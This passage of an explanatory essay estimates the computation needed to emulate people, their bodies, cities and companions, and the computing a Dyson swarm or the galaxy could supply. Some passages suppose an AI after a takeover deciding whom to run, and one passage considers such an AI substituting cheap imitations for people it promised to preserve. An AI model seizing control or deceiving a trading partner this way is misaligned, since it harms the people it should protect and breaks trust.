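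Simpler neuron models would also need less computation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them biologically detailed. A second version used only point neurons and gave results consistent with the first. If point neurons were good enough for a whole human brain, they would take at most about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the total with event-driven synapses would be about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s before adding learning (calculated here). The mouse result is encouraging, but it concerns the activity of one small area and doesn't test whether a simplified brain would keep a person's memories or keep learning as that person would.

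### Matching human abilities is a different target

Some estimates for the human brain are lower still. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do, typically by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate and a few operations per spike. This resembles event-driven simulation. Carlsmith found results between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The functional method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

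The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to limit how much computing it could be doing. Erasing one bit of information takes at least the *Landauer limit*, an amount of energy equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. A brain runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second (calculated here). If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that either. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight but thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computing than such bounds allow. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals around. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a result Carlsmith had not checked.

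Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

But Carlsmith was asking how much computation it takes to do what people can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper as well as an average reviewer. He explicitly leaves out continuity with a particular human's identity, so a program could meet his standard without having anyone's memories. Ray Kurzweil's estimates, which Carlsmith lists, show how much the answer can depend on the target. Kurzweil got 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second by scaling up from working models of small brain areas, but he allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation that would reproduce a personality.

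The gap might not be real, because people differ mainly in the values stored in their synapses, and different values don't obviously need more arithmetic. So 10^15 FLOP/s could be enough for a particular person too, if someone could find the right program. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the right software exists and doesn't address how hard it would be to create.

### Training a smaller copy

*Distillation* is one way to look for that program. It trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, in this case the full emulation.

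Researchers have already done this for single neurons. In *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023), a standard program simulates a detailed neuron with up to 1,278 synapses scattered over its branches. Each synapse receives its own random train of spikes, and the program records these inputs and the resulting voltage in the cell body. A small artificial network then trains on the recordings until its predicted voltage is close to the simulated one. The network also copies any mistakes in the detailed model, and it may go wrong on inputs unlike the random ones it trained on.

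Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, showed that a network of five to eight layers can accurately reproduce a detailed model of a large cortical neuron. According to *Functional Connectome* (2022), the best fit had seven hidden layers of 128 units. When NMDA receptors were removed from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough.

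The learned neuron takes less computation than the very detailed model it was trained on, but replacing the cortex's neurons one by one like this would still take more than the whole event-driven emulation. The connections between seven layers of 128 units take about 200,000 operations each time the network runs. Running it once a millisecond for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s (calculated here).

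Larger savings would have to come from replacing whole regions. A replacement only has to send the right signals to the rest of the brain, without simulating the neurons that originally produced them. The AI could run the full emulation, record every spike that enters or leaves a region, train a network on the recording, and replace the region with that network. *Functional Connectome* tries a simple version, in which one network learns to copy another with some brain-like features, and then uses a more realistic model of circuits around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Neither model came from a real person's brain, so the experiment can't show whether a replacement would preserve anyone's memories.

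Recording activity inside the brain provides far more training data than watching the person. If neurons fire once a second on average, a brain produces 86 billion spikes a second, while someone talking produces two or three words. Distillation from internal activity could be fairly quick if the brain divides neatly into regions. It would take far longer if the brain doesn't divide that way and the AI has only words and movements to train on.

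### Why years are harder to copy than seconds

A person's synapses hardly change over a few seconds, so to imitate someone for that long, the copy only has to learn how a nearly fixed brain responds. One day of emulated life contains more than 17,000 separate five-second examples. To learn how someone changes over ten years, the copy needs examples that each take ten years of emulated life to produce. Small errors also compound, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out about brain models in general. A copy that is slightly too quick to forgive might respond as the original would in almost every conversation, yet have different friends and a different marriage after ten years.

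Producing training data also takes computation, which can cancel the saving. *Deep learning approaches to surrogates for solving the diffusion equation* (2021) calculates this for a network that predicts how substances spread through tissue. Each prediction was about 1,000 times faster than the direct calculation, but after counting the time for training and data, the network saved time overall only if researchers used it more than 57,300 times. Likewise, if an AI has to run someone's full emulation for 20 years to collect training data, it saves nothing unless it then runs the optimised copy for more than 20 years.

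If emulations are conscious, the person has already lived those 20 years by then. Distillation would be a strange choice for an AI that wanted to avoid running people, or that planned to run each only briefly.

The AI could reduce this burden by running a few thousand people in full and training one general network to predict behaviour from brain records. It could then make copies of everyone else that need little computing, without running those people in full. This might work well for whatever people have in common. For anything peculiar to one person, the network would have to predict the behaviour of a brain that had never been run, using only its wiring.

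### Computing what people share only once

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one AI model on one cluster of chips might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. The friends share one stored network, and only their conversation records are separate. Could 8.3 billion emulated people share most of a brain in the same way?

Biologically detailed emulations of different people can share little memory. People have the same types of neuron, and the same equations describe them, but nearly all of the memory goes to the synapses, which differ from person to person.

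Distilled copies could share much more, since a common network could contain the grammar of a language or the way people recognise a face. If 99% of each copy were common to everyone, the memory needed per person would fall almost a hundredfold. But the number of operations would hardly fall, because the network would still have to process each person's thoughts separately. The computer can calculate something once for two people only if both are in the same state and receive the same input, which in practice happens only with exact duplicates.

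Sharing also makes each copy more like the average person. If the common network encodes how people usually grieve, and one man's personal part is too small to record that he grieves differently, his copy will grieve like everyone else, and only people who knew him might notice.

### When the copy is no longer the person

An emulation doesn't have to copy the brain perfectly. People stay themselves through illness, bad sleep and years of antidepressants. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after a long course of some drug, recognisable but with different moods and habits. Most people would probably still call it the same person, at least for a while.

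A better test is whether the program's behaviour still depends on what was in that person's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the person's diary doesn't mention, an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A chatbot trained on the diary would most likely invent a memory, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, and its answer might sound just as convincing.

By this test, event-driven simulation loses nothing important, and neither does half precision if learning stays at 32 bits. Pruning is doubtful, especially near 90%. A distilled copy running at 10^15 FLOP/s is the hardest case. A single H100 can reach about that speed on the dense matrix arithmetic used in artificial networks, but its memory holds only about 0.002% of the full emulation's 3.5 petabytes. Much of that data may be redundant, or describe things like balance and digestion that matter little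 to who someone is. But unless almost all of it is dispensable, a copy that fits on one chip would have to invent some of the person's past.

How much this matters to an AI depends on why it runs anyone. If it wants inhabitants for a simulated history, it can invent their childhoods and use whichever convincing imitation needs the least computing. If it cares slightly about the people who were alive at the takeover, even a convincing imitation doesn't give it what it wants. An AI that had promised to preserve people as part of a trade might be tempted to substitute imitations, but a trading partner with access to the brain records could test one by asking about something found only in those records.

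## The cost of bodies, surroundings and other people

A brain running with no input would be worse off than someone in a dark, silent room, who can still feel their own breathing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an embodied emulation has to receive light, sound, and signals from the rest of the body, such as hormones. It also has to act. If an emulated woman reaches for a cup, her arm must move, her fingers must meet resistance, and the cup must move with her hand.

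All of this goes into e, the computing power each person needs beyond the brain itself. A reasonable estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, about 0.002% of the brain's 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the central case. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, the total would hardly change. The estimate is badly wrong in a few cases, mostly ones that involve other people, computers or chemistry.

### Bodies

Programs that simulate bodies already exist, though most are not connected to a simulated brain. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, describes MuJoCo as a widely used physics simulator. Such simulators typically treat a body as rigid segments connected by joints. At each time step they add up the forces from muscles, gravity and contact with the ground, then calculate each segment's next position.

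NeuroMechFly, a virtual fruit fly, has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Its shape comes from X-ray scans of a real fly. According to *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), the first version had simple springs and dampers in place of leg muscles. It walks and grooms itself under the control of programs inspired by biology, not an emulated fly brain.

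Worm models come closer to a full loop, in which movement changes what the animal senses and what it senses changes how it moves. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the models' behaviour is limited and often inaccurate, and that no simulated brain yet controls a rodent body. Researchers simulate human bodies in programs such as OpenSim to test learning algorithms that control arms and legs.

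Moving a skeleton takes little computing. A person has about 200 bones and 600 muscles. At 10,000 operations for each, a thousand times a second, the total is 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Flesh that dents and stretches takes more. Dividing the body into a million small pieces, with 1,000 operations per piece a thousand times a second, would take 10^12 FLOP/s. (The operation counts in this section are assumptions, and the totals are calculated here unless a source is named.)

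The skeleton models leave out most of what a body feels like from inside, such as a full stomach, a fever or the racing heart that comes with fear. These signals change slowly, so simulating them takes very little computing. Updating a thousand hormone levels and similar quantities ten times a second, with 100 operations per update, takes a million FLOP/s. Knowing what the levels should be for a particular person is much harder, and a wrong setting could alter someone's mood as much as a fault in the brain model would.

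Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation has to include the whole nervous system. The spinal cord and gut have under 1% as many neurons as the brain, so emulating them in the same detail might require as much as 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s more. That would be far more than simulating the rest of the body requires, but only 1% of what emulating the brain requires.

### What the senses deliver

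Estimates of sensory input depend on where in the nervous system it is measured. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells, can carry about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye could carry 1.6 gigabits per second. The retina compresses this signal before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which together carry at most 100 megabits per second, assuming 50 spikes a second and two bits per spike. An emulation that begins at the optic nerve needs only the compressed signal.

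*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites figures from the 1980s for all five senses: 10^7 bits per second for vision, 10^6 for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, and 10^3 for taste. The paper treats such estimates as accurate to about an order of magnitude and notes that nobody has produced a modern total for touch. At these rates, the data from all five senses would fit through a good home internet connection.

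But the number of bits is a poor measure of the computing needed to produce them. Whether a dropped glass breaks is one bit, but working it out could take millions of operations. Vision probably needs the most computing. Suppose a program calculates the light reaching two million points, one for each fibre in the two optic nerves, a hundred times a second. At 50,000 operations per point, this takes 10^13 FLOP/s, or about a seventh of what one H100 can do in ordinary arithmetic. More realistic lighting might need ten times as much.

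Two million points, about the resolution of a high-definition screen, is enough because people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. Zheng and Meister describe the impression of detail everywhere as an illusion. The program can therefore put most of its points where the eyes are looking. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that it can even prepare for the next glance, because it has access to the brain that is about to move the eyes.

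### Computing only what someone observes

People use very little of what their senses deliver. Zheng and Meister found that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. A good typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Champions who memorise shuffled decks of cards reach about 18 bits per second, and top Tetris players about 7. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. It therefore counts which key a typist presses, but not slight differences in how hard they press it.

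A simulator might still need to send the brain more than 10 bits a second, because the visual system expects the full stream and the person might look at anything next. Xie and Alanwar also report an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Someone running downstairs, for example, responds to far more information from their feet than they could describe.

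The low rate is more useful for estimating how much of the world has to stay the same from one day to the next. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Everything a person could remember well enough to notice a change in it would therefore fit in about a millionth of the 3.5 petabytes that an unpruned emulation occupies. A simulator could change the grain of a kitchen table every morning without anyone noticing, unless someone had studied or photographed it.

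Computer games already draw only what a player can see, and some generate places only as the player reaches them. Similarly, an empty kitchen in an emulated world needs storage but almost no computing. When its owner comes back after an hour, a formula gives the temperature of the tea she left there, much as event-driven simulation calculates how a synapse changed between signals. A fire in an empty house is harder because no simple formula predicts which walls will fall, but the simulation can produce any plausible ruin unless somebody needs to know how that fire would actually have burned.

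### A shared city

In a city of 1,000 square kilometres with a million emulated people, the air up to a height of 100 metres fills 10^11 one-metre cubes. Updating each cube ten times a second, with 1,000 operations per update, takes 10^15 FLOP/s and simulates wind, rain and smoke for the whole city.

| Part of the simulation | FLOP/s for the city | FLOP/s per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Brains | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^17 |
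| Sights, sounds and other sensations | 10^19 | 10^13 |
| Bodies | 10^18 | 10^12 |
| Air and weather | 10^15 | 10^9 |

The computing in the first three rows grows with the population, but the last row stays the same, so each resident's share of it shrinks as the city fills. With about a hundred residents, the weather would need as much computing as all their bodies and senses together. With a million, it would be a negligible part of the total. Drawing the residents for one another also stays manageable, because each person sees only a small part of the population at once.

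Storing the city also takes little memory. If every square metre of ground has ten square metres of surface above it, counting walls, floors and furniture, and the program stores ten bytes for every square centimetre of that surface, the total is one petabyte, which is less than one resident's unpruned brain needs. The program could generate finer texture when somebody looked closely.

Giving everyone a private city would multiply the weather computation by a million, to 10^21 FLOP/s, but that would still be less than 0.2% of the computation for the brains. Even this is more than necessary, because each city's only inhabitant is never in more than one street at a time.

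### Simulating experience and simulating physics

The best-known estimate of this kind covers all of human history. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, multiplied four numbers:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom gave the result as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but his inputs multiply to about ten times that. He added that an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference to his argument. The formula counts only brains, because he expected their surroundings to need much less computing.

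He reasoned that a simulation only has to keep the people inside it from noticing irregularities. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. Objects in inhabited places may need to be simulated continuously, but the program can make up what an electron microscope shows when somebody uses one. If someone notices an error, the simulator can edit their memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

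An AI that wanted to run people faithfully would have reason to avoid those edits, since they change the person. But it may not need to hide the simulation's missing detail. Bostrom was writing about people who believe their world is the original one, while people who know they are emulations could accept blurry images when they look through a microscope.

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) concluded the opposite, that no universe with physics like ours could simulate even the Earth. He started from the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by the area of its boundary. He then multiplied the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space.

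| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 8.9 × 10^101 joules |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | about 3 × 10^52 joules |
| Earth, coarse detail | 1.2 × 10^-23 metres | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^28 joules |

The first figure is far more than all the energy in the visible universe. The second is roughly the energy released by converting the mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and the simulation would need about that much again at every time step.

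The third is only about two minutes of the Sun's energy output, so the obstacle is speed. Vazza chose this level of detail because detectors have recorded very energetic neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet, and he reasoned that a simulation would have to follow them all the way. Following them requires time steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer would take more than ten million years to simulate one second.

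Bostrom and Vazza could both be right, because they calculated different things. Bostrom estimated what people need to have ordinary experiences. Vazza estimated the most information that could fit inside the Earth at a given resolution, whether or not anyone is looking at it. Covering the whole planet with cities like the one above would take about 4 × 10^21 bits, and Vazza's lowest figure is about 4 × 10^29 times higher.

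Vazza accepts that simulating a single brain, with everything else as a detailed hallucination, would face no obvious computing limit. But he says that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and that this model quickly becomes too demanding to compute once they do physics experiments. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on his paper, Edge and Brown (2026) reply that he asserts this without arguing for it. They think the world only has to be coherent where somebody examines it.

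Edge and Brown seem right about the neutrinos. Physicists observe neutrinos crossing the Earth's core only through detector readings, and a program could generate those readings with the right statistics and show every laboratory the same ones.

Vazza's worry applies more strongly to experiments whose results nobody knows in advance. If emulated chemists want to learn what a new compound would do in the real world, the AI has to work out the answer. Following every atom in one drop of water, with 100 operations per atom and 10^15 steps a second, would take about 5 × 10^38 FLOP/s, enough to run the brains of everyone alive a hundred billion times over. The AI would have to approximate, or do the experiment with real chemicals and copy the result into the simulation.

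### Company

In the shared city, other people need no extra brain computation, because every neighbour's brain is already counted in the total. But for two people to have a normal conversation, they must be running at the same time and at about the same speed, on computers close enough together that signals pass between them without a noticeable delay. Two people on opposite sides of a large swarm of computers around the Sun would wait many minutes for each reply.

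A person emulated alone needs substitutes for other people. Bostrom's 2003 paper calls them "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious, and says it is unclear how much less computing they would take. That probably depends on whom they replace. A short script could play a bus driver, but not a woman's husband of thirty years, who knows stories about her that she has forgotten.

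If an emulated person spends eight hours a day with an average of three substitutes for other people, each as detailed as an emulation, the substitutes need as much computing power as one extra brain running around the clock, which doubles the total. If imitations running at 10^15 FLOP/s were good enough, they would add less than 0.2%.

An AI that wanted to run fewer people would have little reason to use detailed substitutes. Bostrom doubts that something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If he is right, each convincing substitute is one more person. The AI could use the husband's own brain record, but it would then be running him in both his world and his wife's, and the two versions would slowly become different men.

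### When surroundings need more than the brain

Different choices about bodies, scenery and company change the extra computation per person by almost six orders of magnitude:

| What the person has | Extra FLOP/s | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A plain room and a simple body | 10^12 | 0.0002% |
| A shared city and a detailed body | 10^13 | 0.002% |
| A private city with realistic lighting | 10^15 | 0.2% |
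| The same, with an emulated spinal cord and gut | 7 × 10^15 | about 1% |
| Three fully detailed substitutes for eight hours a day | 6 × 10^17 | 100% |

These percentages assume the central case for the brain. For a distilled copy that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the shared city would add 1%, while the private city would need as much computing as the copy. The less computing an AI used for each brain, the more reason it would have to use less for scenery too, or to have people share it.

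Computers inside the simulation could eventually need more computing than either. Bostrom thought that a simulation might have to represent them down to their individual logic elements, because people can check the results, and he noted that simulating our machines might one day take more computing than simulating our brains. The AI could avoid most of the overhead by running the emulated people's programs directly on its own hardware, but it would still have to do the programs' own computation. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on matrix arithmetic, so each person would have to be using roughly 600 of them to match the central case for a brain. Phones and laptops fall far short of that, but a society that kept building AI data centres might reach it. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that simulators could stop a simulated civilization from using that much.

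## How much computation a solar system can supply

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches the Earth. If an AI captured all of it, the AI's operations per second would equal that power divided by the energy each operation takes. The Sun's power is well known, but the energy per operation depends on the hardware and could differ by a factor of millions. Hardware at the limit set by physics could do about 10^44 FLOP/s, and hardware no better than an H100 could do about 4 × 10^37.

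### The least energy a computer can use

The higher figure comes from the Landauer limit, the least energy it takes to erase one bit. A bit can be represented by a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half by the same procedure whichever half it started in. A machine could remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule was confined to the left half. Halving the volume at a constant temperature takes work equal to the Landauer limit, and that energy all becomes heat in the surroundings. No machine can use less energy, because erasure turns two possible starting states into one, and the surroundings have to become more disordered to compensate.

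At 300 kelvin, a warm room temperature, the limit (k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant) is tiny:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit
3.8 × 10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 10^47 bits per second

Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, also get 10^47 bit operations per second, assuming a temperature of 290 kelvin and collectors that are 90% efficient. To convert this to FLOP/s, they suppose that a floating-point operation takes about 1,000 bit operations, since combining every bit of one 32-bit number with every bit of another takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 steps. This gives 10^44 FLOP/s, which they present as an upper limit. The 1,000 is a rough guess. By the same reasoning, 16-bit numbers would need only 256 steps, but a real circuit needs extra steps to carry digits and round the result.

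Living cells suggest that machinery can get fairly close to the Landauer limit. Scharf and Witkowski estimate that when a cell reads genetic instructions to build a protein, adding each amino acid takes roughly ten times the limit, give or take a factor of ten. Computers that efficient would reduce the supply only to about 10^43 FLOP/s, though cells work far more slowly than transistors.

### The same power with existing chips

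The lower figure assumes no progress in chips at all. To do its 67 trillion operations a second, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia. For the whole Sun (calculated here):

67 trillion ÷ 700 ≈ 96 billion FLOP/s per watt
96 billion × 3.8 × 10^26 ≈ 4 × 10^37 FLOP/s

An older estimate was somewhat lower. In *Matrioshka Brain*, published in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) concluded that a computer powered by a star could be 9 × 10^18 times as powerful as the fastest supercomputer of the day, China's Sunway TaihuLight. TaihuLight had a peak speed of 125 petaFLOPS, so the star-powered computer would reach about 10^36 FLOP/s. Part of the difference arises because TaihuLight did fewer operations per joule than an H100.

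10^44 is about 2.5 million times as large as 4 × 10^37. An H100 uses about 10^-11 joules per operation, while a thousand erasures at the Landauer limit take about 3 × 10^-18 joules. The chip uses some of its energy to fetch data and synchronize its circuits. It also loses energy in its switches, each of which stores a 0 or 1 as an electric charge large enough to stand out clearly from thermal noise, and turns the charge's energy into heat when the bit changes.

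A superintelligence that could surround the Sun with computers could presumably also design a better chip than people did in 2022, so the real supply is probably well above 4 × 10^37, though nobody knows by how much.

### Surrounding the Sun with collectors

Both figures require something to capture the light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that captured most of its output. He had in mind a loose collection of objects, each in its own orbit, known as a *Dyson swarm*, rather than the solid shell often seen in science fiction.

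The astronomer Jason Wright (2020), in a review of the idea, shows why a solid shell would fail. The star's gravity pulls equally on all sides of the shell, so no net force keeps it centred, and any small push could set it drifting into the star. The shell would also buckle under its own weight unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known. A swarm avoids both problems because an orbiting satellite needs no support.

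Satellites in a swarm do get in each other's way. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the share of light they would catch if their orbits were random:

share captured = 1 − e^(−A ÷ 4πR²)

A is the total area of the collectors and R is their distance from the star. Collectors with the same total area as a sphere of radius R would catch 63% of the star's light, and three times that area would catch 95%. People have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit around the Earth, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

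The swarm has to get rid of the light it absorbs as heat. It can't store much of the energy, since in less than a thousand years the Sun produces enough to tear Jupiter apart. The swarm therefore warms up until it radiates as much as it absorbs, and its temperature depends on the area it radiates from. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm would settle at about 390 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. To stay at 300 kelvin, it would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun.

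A larger, colder swarm can do more computation, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature. Wright's 2020 formula for the rate is:

bit operations per second = (1 − T ÷ T_Sun) × L ÷ (k × T × ln 2)

Here L is the Sun's power, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature of the swarm and T_Sun is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. The term in brackets is the largest share of the light's energy that any engine could put to use. Except for the 10^49, which is Wright's own figure, the numbers below are calculated here for complete swarms:

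| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Temperature | Collector area (Earth's distance = 1) | Bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,240 K | 0.01 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 1 | 390 K | 1 | 9 × 10^46 |
| 30 | 72 K | 900 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 10,000 | 4 K | 100 million | 10^49 |

Each doubling of the computation takes 16 times as much material. A swarm at a tenth of the Earth's distance would do about a quarter as much computation with 1% of the material, though present chips could not stand the heat. Wright concludes that anyone with limited material should build as close to the star as the hardware allows.

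### Why nested swarms add little

In the late 1990s, the futurist Robert Bradbury proposed the *Matrioshka brain*, a set of Dyson swarms nested like the Russian dolls it is named after, each powered by the waste heat of the one inside it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) describes an innermost swarm that takes in starlight at about 5,000 kelvin and gives off heat at 300 kelvin. The next swarm uses that heat and gives off its own at perhaps 100 kelvin, and so on outward until the last swarm is barely warmer than empty space.

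This looks like free computation, but Wright's 2023 paper shows that at the Landauer limit the inner swarms add nothing. Let C stand for 4L ÷ (3k ln 2), T1 for the temperature of an inner swarm and T2 for that of an outer one:

inner swarm: C × (1/T1 − 1/T_Sun)
outer swarm: C × (1/T2 − 1/T1)
both together: C × (1/T2 − 1/T_Sun)

The inner temperature cancels out, so the two swarms together could do only as much computation as the outer one could alone. With an inner swarm at 400 kelvin and an outer one at 100, for example, the inner swarm would do about 24% of the computation and the outer one 76%. The factor of 4/3 in C, which Wright's 2020 formula left out, reflects the disorder that radiation carries. Including it would raise every rate in the table by a third.

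Every erased bit adds a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, to the surroundings. A swarm can erase bits only as fast as it can shed that entropy, and that rate depends on its outermost surface. A Matrioshka brain therefore benefits from its cold outer layer, not from having several layers. If its engines were less than ideal, the inner swarms would reduce the total computation.

Nesting swarms can help computers that run far above the Landauer limit, as present ones do. An H100's energy per operation doesn't fall in proportion to its temperature, so energy that has passed through one swarm is nearly as useful to the next. Wright calculates that five swarms, at temperatures from 1,000 kelvin down to 10, could together do useful work equal to 3.56 times the Sun's output. That would raise the cautious figure to about 1.4 × 10^38 FLOP/s (calculated here) if the chips worked at all those temperatures.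 But the 10-kelvin swarm would need 810,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvin. Two or three swarms are more plausible, and would at most roughly double the supply.

### What could reduce the supply

The simplest losses come from converting sunlight into electricity and from running chips below their peak speed. Wright puts the efficiency of present solar panels in space at about 20%, which would cut 4 × 10^37 FLOP/s to about 7 × 10^36. CerebroSim, the 2026 brain simulation, sustained only about 1% of its computers' peak speed. If emulations did no better, the useful supply would be just under 10^35 FLOP/s (calculated here). Better chips and programs could recover most of this loss, but a strict calculation for 2022 hardware should include it.

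Materials are less of an obstacle than they might seem. At the Earth's distance, a square metre of collector receives enough sunlight for two H100s, so the whole Sun could power about 5.5 × 10^23 of them. If each chip weighed 10 kilograms, including its share of the panels, memory and radiators, together they would weigh slightly less than the Earth. Lacki estimates that a swarm of inhabited structures as heavy as building walls would take 60 Earth masses, but notes that solar panels could be far thinner. The supply of suitable elements is a tighter limit than total mass, because Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium. The four rocky planets together have about twice the mass of the Earth, though dismantling them would take time.

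Waste heat limits how tightly an AI could pack its computers. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury (1999) described a hypothetical computer the size of a sugar cube that used 100,000 watts. Pumping coolant through it would take tens of percent of its power. In a computer the size of a planet, he thought, pumping coolant would take more than 99.999% of the power. Spreading the hardware in thin sheets avoids this, because each part can radiate its heat straight into space, but it also puts the parts farther apart.

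A swarm of H100s would run short of memory before processing speed. An emulation in the central case needs about 20,000 of them to hold its data but only about 9,000 to do its arithmetic, so the swarm could run fewer than half as many people as its speed alone would allow. At 10^44 FLOP/s, the AI would need new kinds of memory as well as new processors. Keeping the emulation's ratio of memory to speed would take about 3 × 10^41 bytes. If each bit took a million atoms, this memory would need about 2% as many atoms as the Earth contains (calculated here), which is a lot but not impossible.

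An AI could fill the swarm with emulations and lose almost nothing to signal delay if it grouped the hardware for each person and each city together. In the central case, the 20,000 H100s for one person's emulation would need about 10,000 square metres of collectors. That is a square 100 metres across, which light crosses in a third of a microsecond. The computers for a city of a million people would cover a square about 100 kilometres across, which light crosses in less than a millisecond. Delay matters much more for a single calculation spread across the whole swarm. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm with the radius of the Earth's orbit, so a calculation in which every part constantly needed results from every other part would spend nearly all its time waiting. For this reason, Bradbury said that a larger Matrioshka brain thinks more slowly.

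### What could increase it

The coldest swarm in the table does about a hundred times as many bit operations as one at the Earth's distance, which would put the supply near 10^46 FLOP/s. Reaching 4 kelvin takes an enormous area and so extremely thin material. Wright calculates that one Jupiter mass of film tens of nanometres thick would make a sphere 9,000 times as large as the Earth's orbit. Sunlight pushes a sheet lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre outward more strongly than the Sun's gravity pulls it in. The film would weigh about a tenth of a gram per square metre, so it would blow away unless something held it in place. It would also leave almost no mass for computers. Wright thinks temperatures around 100 kelvin are plausible and temperatures near the minimum are unlikely.

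*Reversible computing* could raise the supply further by erasing fewer bits. An ordinary circuit that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 discards the information about which two numbers it added. A reversible circuit keeps one of them along with the sum, so it can run backwards and recover the other. After a long calculation, the machine copies out the answer, then runs the whole calculation in reverse to clear its working memory without erasing anything. In principle, any computation can work this way.

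Bradbury pointed out that a reversible computer needs more circuits and more storage, and spends time unwinding its calculations. Its parts also lose a little energy to friction. Every real machine makes errors and has to erase bits to correct them, so Wright expects the Landauer limit to apply to the corrections even if it doesn't apply to the calculation itself. If only one operation in a thousand needed an erasure, the 10^44 FLOP/s would become 10^47 (calculated here). No one has shown that a large computer could reach that ratio at a useful speed.

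Other energy sources are mostly other stars. Brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine steadily as stars do, are poor sources. Scharf and Witkowski put their output between 10^21 and 10^23 watts, at most about 0.03% of the Sun's. Ageing giant stars are much better. Red giants typically shine several hundred times as brightly as the Sun, according to Lacki. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin and Adams for computing in the dust around an ageing giant, in layers that together would be about as large as the Solar System and radiate at around 100 kelvin. The Sun will become a red giant in several billion years, and any swarm still around it would have to move outward or overheat.

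### From one star to a galaxy

The Milky Way has something like 10^11 stars, but the average star is somewhat dimmer than the Sun. Lacki gives the galaxy's total output as 6.5 × 10^10 times the Sun's. At that output, the galaxy would supply about 6.5 × 10^54 FLOP/s at the Landauer limit, or 2.6 × 10^48 with hardware like the H100.

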